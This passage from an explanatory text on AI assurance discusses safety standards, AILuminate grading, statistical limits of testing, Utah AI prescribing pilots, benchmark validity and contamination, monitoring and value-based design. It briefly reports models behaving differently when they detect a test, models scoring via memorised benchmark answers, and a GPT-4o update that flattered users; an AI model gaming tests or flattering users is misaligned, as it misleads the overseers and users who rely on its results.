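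The draft also partly addresses the problem of the disadvantaged tenth. Under its sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft gives no figure for what counts as disproportionate, so if self-driving cars halved deaths among car passengers but slightly increased deaths among cyclists, an official would have to decide whether the increase was acceptable under the principle. A cyclist might reasonably ask why any increase should be allowed.

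### No worse than the old product

When a product replaces another, the old one can serve as the benchmark. Many medical devices can be sold in the United States if their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Similarly, French railway engineers hold that a new system should be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Regulators like this approach because the old product has a track record and they don't have to defend a level of risk from first principles.

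Using an old product as the benchmark assumes that it was acceptable. If a company's previous method of shortlisting job applicants was unfair to women, software that is equally unfair will pass.

Standards of this type can also loosen over time. Suppose a regulator approves a new version of the symptom chatbot if it misses at most 10% more emergencies than the version before, because tests can't reliably detect a smaller difference. If the first version misses 2% of emergencies, the chatbot could miss 3.2% after five updates, even though every version passed. Comparing every version with the first would prevent this, as long as somebody keeps the first version available for testing.

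It may also be unclear what the product replaces. Without the chatbot, a patient might call a nurse at three in the afternoon but search the internet or go to sleep at three in the morning. A chatbot that is worse than the nurse could still be much better than nothing, so the right comparator depends on the time of day. The second aim of the Automated Vehicles Act raises a similar question. A robotaxi that takes passengers from buses could add traffic and collisions even if it drives better than most people.

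### Grading chatbots against other chatbots

For a general-purpose chatbot, there may be no suitable human or older product to compare it with. The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons compares chatbots with other AI systems. Its official English test sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. The prompts are written as if by malicious or vulnerable users who either ask openly for something harmful or use a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models then checks each response against written guidelines, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of responses that violate them.

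MLCommons grades a system mostly by comparing its score with a reference score. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the technical paper for version 1.0, the reference score comes only from "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and which developers can obtain fairly freely. MLCommons takes the two with the fewest violations and uses the worse score. The table gives the grade boundaries, and the last column shows what they would mean if the reference system violated the guidelines in 1% of its responses, or 120 times.

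| Grade | Boundary | Violations in 12,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference score | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 360 or more |

The MLCommons website gives the same scale for the current benchmark.

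Four of the five grades depend on the reference score, so a chatbot's grade can change even if the chatbot does not. A chatbot with a score of 0.8% is Good when the reference score is 1%. If better small models come out and the reference score falls to 0.5%, the same chatbot has 1.6 times as many violations as the reference and is only Fair. The paper describes this as intentional, because the reference is expected to improve and to raise expectations of safety with it. This suits a field where models improve every few months. However, a clinic that relies on the grade needs to know its date, and the scale could also become more lenient if small models got worse.

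A relative grade also doesn't measure whether the field as a whole is safe enough. By design, at least two accessible systems always earn Good or better. If every chatbot on the market gave dangerous answers a tenth of the time, the best of the small ones would still be graded Good. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as "a competitive level of safety" given the state of the art in one answer, and as "the minimum acceptable level" in another. Only the first description follows from the method, because a comparison between chatbots can't establish how much harm people should tolerate.

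The same document says that good grades indicate lower risk than the reference models, not an absence of risk. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which presents results for French, adds that a good result only means the test found no critical weaknesses. It rates Mistral Large with an added filter as Very Good, and two small models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini, as Good. Three more systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, qualified for inclusion but have no grades, because their providers forbid benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

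The grade would be of limited use to our clinic. For medical questions, AILuminate counts a response as a violation if it gives advice without a disclaimer, so a chatbot that told a heart attack patient to rest could avoid a violation by adding that it was not a doctor. The paper lists inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark doesn't test. The benchmark doesn't measure usefulness either, so a chatbot could pass by refusing to answer anything, although MLCommons believes such systems are rare.

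### Fixed limits and reasonable efforts

Excellent is the only AILuminate grade with an absolute limit. A fixed limit is easy to understand and doesn't change with competitors' performance. MLCommons set this one beyond what current systems achieved, to encourage progress. That is nearly enough to justify it as a goal for developers, but making it a condition for sale would require an argument that a 0.1% violation rate is tolerable and 0.2% is not.

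A fixed percentage limit can allow very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people use the service. A chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies would miss about one every two years at our clinic. In a national service with a million conversations a week and the same share of emergencies, it would miss 100 every week. Each patient faces the same risk in both cases, and the national service helps far more people, so perhaps the limit should be the same. But a health minister might still want a stricter limit for the national service, because a single bad update would affect the whole country at once.

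British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" instead of setting a single number. A company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose the chatbot company could have nurses review uncertain cases for £300,000 a year, which would prevent ten missed emergencies at £30,000 each. If preventing a missed emergency is worth £50,000, the company has to do it. Having nurses review every case might cost another £3 million and prevent only two more missed emergencies, at £1.5 million each, so the company could refuse.

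This method accounts for what technology can do, and it stops a company from doing the bare minimum when doing more would cost little. But it depends on honest estimates of cost, and the company usually knows the costs much better than the regulator. It also requires putting a price on harm. Many people accept that for road barriers, but a rule against racial discrimination loses much of its purpose if a lender can say that fairness was too expensive.

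Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the method with fixed limits. It generally regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies must do what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. This protects people from a very dangerous product whose maker can't afford to improve it. AI products could have a similar arrangement, at least for physical safety, where deaths are fairly easy to count.

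Words such as "reasonable" and "acceptable" leave the public with little idea of what a certificate guarantees. Some respondents to the Department for Transport thought the UN regulation's phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" was too vague to apply. They also saw a possible conflict with the Automated Vehicles Act, which uses the term "acceptably safe".

### How a standard becomes almost law

Committees, rather than governments, write most formal standards. National standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, are members of ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, have set up a joint committee to write standards for the EU's AI Act. National bodies send experts to the committees to draft a text, then comment and vote on it.

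The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and standards supply the technical detail. For instance, the Act says that a high-risk system, such as hiring software, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard that the European Commission requests for this purpose and the European standards bodies adopt is called a harmonised standard. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

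The presumption helps companies because a developer that follows the standard can point to it if an official asks whether its software is accurate enough, and the official would then have to show that something was wrong. A developer that doesn't follow the standard can still sell its product, but must find its own way to prove that the product complies. The presumption applies only once the Official Journal has cited the standard, so adoption by a committee isn't enough. According to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to a different EU law, companies could not yet use the presumption under that law in July 2026 because the Official Journal had not cited any standards for it.

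The AI Act's standards were late. The Commission had asked for them by April 2025, which gave many countries about two years to agree on a subject with few established practices. The committee could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

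In November 2025, the European Commission warned that the lack of standards, along with delays in appointing authorities and assessors, could raise costs for businesses and slow innovation. It proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, with final start dates in case these never arrived. The EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in July 2026. Its introduction, in the Council of the EU's version, cites "the delayed preparation of standards" as part of the background.

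The adopted law sets fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) summarises the changes. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and access to essential services, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The law also delayed the date for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Machinery no longer has to comply directly with the full set of high-risk rules, and the law left the details to later legislation.

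People ranked or scored by software will therefore wait 16 more months for most of the Act's protections. But fixed dates are probably better than the Commission's original proposal. If the standards are late again, the duties will still apply, and companies will have to show compliance without the presumption. Under the proposal, delays by the standards committees would have postponed the duties, at least for a while, and some committee members work for companies that have to comply.

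### Who sits on the committees

Critics of this system object that it lets engineers from industry settle questions about people's rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would take place in standards bodies. A standard on bias, for example, might have to set the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women. Parliament left that decision to a committee most voters will never hear of.

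Companies have an advantage in setting standards because the work is technical and takes years. A large company can pay several employees to do it, while a charity may struggle to send one. In early 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the European committee on AI came from companies or consultancies. This matters even if the members act in good faith, because people who build hiring software know what is expensive to test but may never have met anyone whom such software rejected unfairly.

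The standards bodies reply that their process is open and works by consensus, so no single company can dictate the result. National bodies publish drafts for comment, and EU law requires the European organisations to make it easier for consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses to take part. The Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard. The standards are voluntary. Supporters say the standards deal with methods of measurement and documentation and leave political choices to legislators.

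The process is open, but consumer groups and unions can only advise on European standards, while national bodies vote on them. The argument that the standards are voluntary is less persuasive, because the presumption of conformity makes any other way of complying riskier and more expensive. If committees do only choose methods, somebody else has to choose the limits. For example, a standard may specify how to measure the difference in error rates between men and women but not how large it may be. Where the law requires only that the limit be appropriate, the company selling the product will often choose it.

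MLCommons faces similar criticism over AILuminate because employees of AI companies helped to develop it. MLCommons answers that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and that companies have little long-term incentive to cheat. That may be enough to stop the test from favouring one company, but it doesn't address the companies' shared interest in a scale on which most of them do well. *AILuminate* acknowledges that there was no public comment period and that the guidelines follow American cultural norms.

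Moving the decision to a government department helps with accountability, because voters can remove a government, but it doesn't guarantee that the people affected will take part. The Department for Transport received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence on self-driving cars. Organisations sent 65 of them, including 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers, seven trade bodies and seven developers or manufacturers. No disability group responded, although the principles are supposed to protect disabled pedestrians, among others. The public workshops reached people who would not have answered a call for evidence, and standards committees could hold similar workshops before choosing a limit.

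## How a product is shown to meet a standard

The second premise of the argument for assurance is that testers can show that a product meets its standard and continues to meet it. The symptom chatbot in the running example caught 394 of 400 emergencies, or 98.5%, and the standard required 98%. A chatbot that missed 2.9% of emergencies in the long run would do at least this well in about one test out of 20, so the product may still fall short of the standard even though it scored above 98% on this test.

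### What a clean record shows

The arithmetic is simplest when a product makes no mistakes in testing. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. It gets one case right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any failure rate that would make this result very unlikely, say with a probability below 5%. The highest failure rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

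Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the 3 in the rule rises to about 4.7, and the tester needs around 47,000 trials. The rule means that a product at or beyond the limit would get through the trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a product that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on how good such products usually are.

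Strict tests also fail some good products. To show with the same confidence that it misses at most 2% of emergencies, our chatbot could miss only three of the 400. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 1% would fail that test 57% of the time. If the test had 2,000 emergencies, the limit would be 29 misses, and the same chatbot would pass about 98% of the time. A larger test protects the company as well as the patients, but somebody has to pay doctors to write and grade five times as many cases.

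### A few hundred patients in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its app prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The app uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose from a preapproved set of treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It serves only adults, prescribes only treatments that go on the skin, and doesn't handle severe acne.

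*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With no errors in 500 cases, it could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 errors in 10,000 prescriptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering about 500 further patients, which would lower the upper bound to 0.5%, or 50 errors in 10,000.

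Nolla Health's app probably won't have an error-free record if every disagreement with a clinician counts as an error. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. With 96% agreement, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. Four disagreements in 100 would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9%. Many disagreements about acne cream are presumably harmless differences of opinion, so someone has to define an error before counting starts.

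Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none of those contained a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%, far lower than the first 500 patients can establish. But that bound applies only if the cases resembled the patients who now use the app and someone competent checked every answer. The pilot can also show whether the app works with badly lit photographs and whether patients get better, which stored cases may not show.

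The error rate for a smaller group can also remain uncertain even when no errors are found overall. If only ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, finding no errors among them is consistent with an error rate of up to 26% for that group. (The rule of three gives 30% because it overestimates the limit slightly for such small numbers.) A physician who reviews the same photographs as the app may also miss the same things.

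The weekly sample will be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the app eventually issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them seriously wrong, and doctors review 50. They would have a 5% chance of seeing each week's error, so on average it would take them 20 weeks to see one.

For acne cream this may be good enough, since a wrong prescription will rarely do serious harm. Utah's earlier pilot is harder to judge. In it, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for hypertension, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after both. Renewing a drug is safer than choosing one, but a mistake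 with a diabetes drug can do much more harm than a mistake with a skin cream, and the pilot is only two to three times as large as the one for acne.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but the office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. For the Nolla pilot, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the pilot is not an endorsement and forbids the company to imply one in its advertising.

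### Counting crashes

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that the cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them.

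Robotaxi companies, carrying paying passengers, have since driven much further than a hundred test cars could. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published the Waymo research, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It found an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

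The same mileage is too low to show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even with no fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Researchers can learn faster from more frequent events, such as minor crashes and hard braking, but only if cars that brake hard less often also kill fewer people, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

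### Does the test measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Some tests use a substitute, such as hard braking for danger or written cases for real patients. A doctor who writes a test case mentions the chest pain, the sweating and the family history of heart disease, but a real patient may type only that they feel a bit off and ask whether a curry caused it.

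A model can do much better on a test by itself than people do when they use it for the same task. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Three language models that received the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models to work out what was wrong named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a test that supplies every detail can't measure that.

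Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such problems across the field. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a language model then cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers selected 445 benchmark tests from those papers and answered 21 questions about each test, covering what it was meant to measure, how its makers chose the tasks and how they scored the answers.

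| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". In 12.3% of benchmarks, the makers relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and in another 27% they did so in part. Relying on convenient data can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems is poor evidence of how it handles awkward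 numbers.

Two reviewers rating the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review and those in specialist journals, so a medical test written for certification might do better. But assessors often start from public benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the EU, advises most assessors to begin by surveying what is available.

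One way to check a test is to compare its results with those of other tests. If two tests both measure medical judgement, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on an unrelated test, such as one of grammar. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks.

Official guidance on benchmark tests is new. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft, AI 800-2, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (Smith, 2026), the draft advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, check whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only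 a proxy, state the uncertainty in the score, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. A companion NIST document uses data from 22 models to demonstrate statistical methods for estimating that uncertainty.

The International Network's document builds on the draft. It advises evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample, and warns that automation can favour qualities that are easy for a machine to score. A machine can easily check whether our chatbot's answer contains the word "emergency", but not whether a frightened patient would understand it. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so an assessor would still have to decide what a score implies for a clinic. NIST has also drafted a framework for organisations that want to design tests for their own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*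 (2026).

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a product is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 AI models working as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps. The same agent often got different results from the same task under identical conditions, and rewording a request could make it fail. Suppose two agents both score 70%. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so its owner can give the rest to a person. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task, so it gets any given task right five times in a row only 17% of the time, and nobody can predict when it will fail.

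Accuracy improved steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. The Princeton researchers therefore recommend running each task several times. Repetition measures consistency but doesn't add new cases, so handling the same 400 emergencies correctly five times doesn't show that a chatbot could handle 2,000 different ones.

### How tests spoil

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which can include published tests. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind.

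SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the best-known benchmark for AI coding. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had helped select the problems, said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, by amounts that differ between models, so no fixed adjustment can correct the scores. A model that passes a faulty test may have memorized the answer, because that is the easiest way to pass a test that is wrongly strict.

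A company can also spoil a test without anyone seeing the questions. Suppose our chatbot company's product really misses 3% of emergencies. In a test with 400 emergencies, the product has a 15% chance of catching at least 98%. If the company makes ten versions that are equally bad but make their mistakes independently, there is an 81% chance that at least one reaches 98%. The company may release that version, honestly believing it is the best. On a fresh set of cases, that version's chance of reaching 98% would again be 15%.

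*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A few large companies privately tested many versions and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said it wasn't unfair for one company to submit more versions than another. Equal access to private testing would make the ranking fairer to companies, but the published scores would still be too high.

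Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars once kept their emissions down only under laboratory conditions.

### Why a result lapses

Even a perfect test result applies only to one version of a product, with particular users and settings. Developers update AI products far more often than carmakers redesign brakes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests, none of which measured flattery specifically. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model may not know exactly what has changed when that firm updates the model.

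A product can also get worse without an update if its users change. Suppose our chatbot misses 1% of emergencies among patients under 65 and 5% among older patients. If older patients make up 20% of the emergencies in the test, the overall miss rate is 1.8%, and the chatbot meets the 98% standard. In a seaside town where they make up 60%, the same chatbot misses 3.4% and no longer meets the standard.

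Settings matter for the same reason. A clinic might ask for shorter answers or a more reassuring tone, and a reassuring chatbot could well send fewer people to hospital. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that controlled tests cannot reproduce how varied real use is, and that AI systems often give different answers to the same input. It concludes that testing has to continue after release.

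The road evidence has this weakness too, because Waymo's 56.7 million miles cover several years and many versions of its software. They support confidence in the current version only if the updates didn't make the cars more dangerous. That is a reasonable assumption about a company that tests its updates well, but a mileage total can't establish it.

### What it costs to keep the evidence fresh

Keeping test cases secret prevents most leaks. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers cannot see. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks. The arrangement matters because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every secret question as soon as the tester asks it. Unless the company hands over its model, the tester has to trust the company's promise not to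 keep the questions.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a test, such as those in SWE-bench Verified. A tester can publish old cases once it has replaced them, but new cases cost money. If three doctors each spend five minutes on each of the chatbot's 2,000 cases, the work takes 500 hours and costs £50,000 at £100 an hour. Replacing every case for each monthly update would cost £600,000 a year, as much as six clinics would pay for the chatbot at £100,000 each. Replacing a fifth of the cases each time would cut the yearly cost to £120,000, though the company might gradually learn something about the other four-fifths from its scores.

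Retesting after every change also delays improvements. If a company discovers that its chatbot ignores one symptom of meningitis, patients need the correction immediately, but a hasty correction could cause the chatbot to miss something else. A certifier could allow urgent fixes after a short test and require the full test later. American medical device regulators let a company agree in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. Some commercial schemes retest every quarter, which is easier to plan but can leave a bad update in use for up to three months.

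Monitoring a product in use avoids unrealistic test cases, but someone has to find out what happened to the users. In a national service with a million conversations a week, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 3% would increase missed emergencies from 100 a week to 150, far too large a change to be chance. A statistician could detect it within a week if hospital records were linked to the conversations, whereas a single clinic would see too few emergencies to notice the same rise. Linking the records would require staff, agreements with hospitals and access to private medical information.

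Monitoring is also immature. NIST held three workshops on it in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues report that methods and even common terms are only beginning to develop, and that organisations struggle to detect gradual changes, share information about incidents and hire suitable staff.

Incident reports take less work to gather, because users and staff notice the errors. But mistakes that nobody recognises go unreported, and people often don't bother to report the ones they notice. If people report one serious error in ten, the error rate could still be as high as 3% when 1,000 patients have reported none, compared with 0.3% if every error were reported. Reports are much better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. The Princeton researchers recommend a system for AI similar to the one in aviation, where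 anonymous, structured reports have helped to make flying safer.

### What a proof can guarantee

A test covers only the cases that somebody included, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible case. In formal verification, an engineer describes the program and the required property in the same exact language, then proves that the program always has the property. Another program checks each step of the proof.

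Suppose the chatbot begins with a form of 20 yes-or-no questions, and the company wants the emergency number to appear whenever a patient ticks "chest pain". The form has just over a million possible combinations of answers. A proof can cover all of them, including combinations no patient has ever entered, so the rule of three isn't needed. After an update, the company can run the proof checker again with little effort, and the proof will fail if the update broke the property.

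Such proofs used to take a lot of work. The original proof for seL4, a small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write many such proofs, so labour is becoming less of an obstacle. The harder problem is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The chatbot recommends emergency care to every patient who needs it" is not exact, because nobody can define "needs it" in terms of the words a patient might type, and a clinic that had such a definition could use it instead of the chatbot.

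Only some of the acne app's properties can be proved. An engineer could prove that it never prescribes anything outside the preapproved set or to anyone whose recorded age is under 18. No proof could show that it recognises acne in every photograph, because acne has no exact definition in terms of pixels. It may be possible to prove that a slight change in brightness never alters the app's severity score, but the score could still be wrong.

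A lender could prove that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. This would rule out one kind of absurd decision, but it would not show that the lender's other criteria are fair.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about the world. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if it starts to brake after half a second and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 10 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking. An engineer could prove that the software never drives at this speed unless the sensors report at least 50 metres of clear road. That proof doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time if the road is icy or the sensors overlook a child, and only tests and experience can show how often that happens. A buyer who reads that a product is "formally verified" therefore needs to know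 which property the proof covers and what it assumes.

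## How societal values become requirements that can be checked

Before anyone can test or prove that a lender's software is fair, somebody has to say exactly what fairness requires. Premise 3 of the argument for assurance is that people can do this for every value that matters, and that the resulting requirements still protect what they cared about.

### Values, preferences, rights and policies

Societal values are the goals and limits that a society wants its products to respect, such as safety, fairness, privacy and human control. They differ from preferences, because people can want things they have no good reason to want. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) gives the example of people who find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age. Their preference doesn't make discrimination valuable. On this view, a poll showing that most people want something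 is evidence about society's values but doesn't settle what they are.

A legal right is a claim that someone can enforce. European data protection law gives patients a right to see the data a company holds about them, and a court can order the company to hand it over. Privacy as a value covers more than any such right. In much of the United States, a shop can legally infer that a customer is pregnant from her purchases, though many customers would call that an invasion of privacy.

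A company's policy is an instruction that the company can change. If the symptom chatbot's maker deletes conversations after 30 days because its managers decided to, the policy serves privacy, but the managers could change it next month.

Even people who agree that a product should serve the public may have different values in mind. Ganapati and Desouza (2024), in *Public Value Principles for Secure and Trusted AI*, call public value a contested notion and describe a classification with four frames. These include values such as public participation (political), due process (legal), expertise and neutrality (organisational) and cost savings (market). A benefits office that uses software to reject claims faster may save money but deny claimants due process.

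### Hens and health apps

Van de Poel's "values hierarchy" is a method for turning values into something an engineer can build. It has three levels: the value at the top, then norms that define what respecting the value means in a particular context, then design requirements that make the norms specific.

Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which van de Poel applied the method to hen housing. The value is animal welfare, and one of the norms is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor area per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of that area.

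An inspector can check these requirements with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and the audience asked whether anyone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that this question matters morally but said that the method doesn't cover it, because the hierarchy starts after somebody has decided what to build.

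The three levels also leave out an important choice, as the Delft institute's report points out. Before designers can derive norms from a value, they have to decide what the value means. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy, each of which would lead to a different health app:

- If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while.
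- If privacy is control, patients should decide who sees what. The app then needs a screen where they can make and change these decisions, and a database that keeps track of them.
- If privacy is "contextual integrity", information should go only where people in that setting would find it appropriate, for example to a doctor but not to an employer. The designers have to work out these norms beforehand and build them into the app.

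A symptom chatbot that stored all conversations forever but let patients choose who could read theirs would do well if privacy means control and badly if it means secrecy. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the chatbot and still disagree about whether it respects privacy.

### From privacy to a number

IEEE 7000 is a standard for considering values when designing a system. The engineering association IEEE approved it in 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the standard has four main processes: exploring the context, finding and ranking the values at stake, turning them into requirements, and designing the product to reduce the risk that it won't meet those requirements. A fifth process deals with transparency.

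Spiekermann and Winkler, who both worked on the standard, use privacy as an example in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). Informed consent is one quality that contributes to privacy. The requirement is that users can consent easily, using information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". The company then lists what could prevent this and adds a safeguard against each threat. It records every link between these steps in a "value register", so an auditor can trace a feature back to the value it is meant to serve.

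No one can test whether something is "comprehensible" without a number to measure it against. The table follows the symptom chatbot example through to an indicator, using invented figures. It assumes that the chatbot's maker understands privacy as control.

| Level | What the company writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | Patients control their own information | Limits on how much the company collects |
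| Norm | Patients give informed consent | Relatives whom patients mention in conversations |
| Requirement | Any adult can find and understand the privacy notice | Whether patients can refuse and still get help |
| Indicator | Of 200 test readers, 90% find the notice within two taps and answer four out of five questions about it correctly | Patients who are ill, frightened or in a hurry |

Each of these omissions is defensible, because a requirement that covered everything people mean by privacy would be as vague as the word itself. But the omissions accumulate. All 200 readers could understand that the company is going to sell their data, and an assessor who only runs the final test won't notice what has been left out.

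### Grades from A to G

VDE SPEC 90012, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, grades AI products on five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It divides each value into criteria and each criterion into indicators, which are mostly questions about the product or its maker. The possible answers, called observables, earn grades from A to G. VDE (2022) modelled the scheme on the energy labels on household appliances. The specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), warns that people cannot simply deduce the lower levels from the higher ones and have to make new value judgements at each level.

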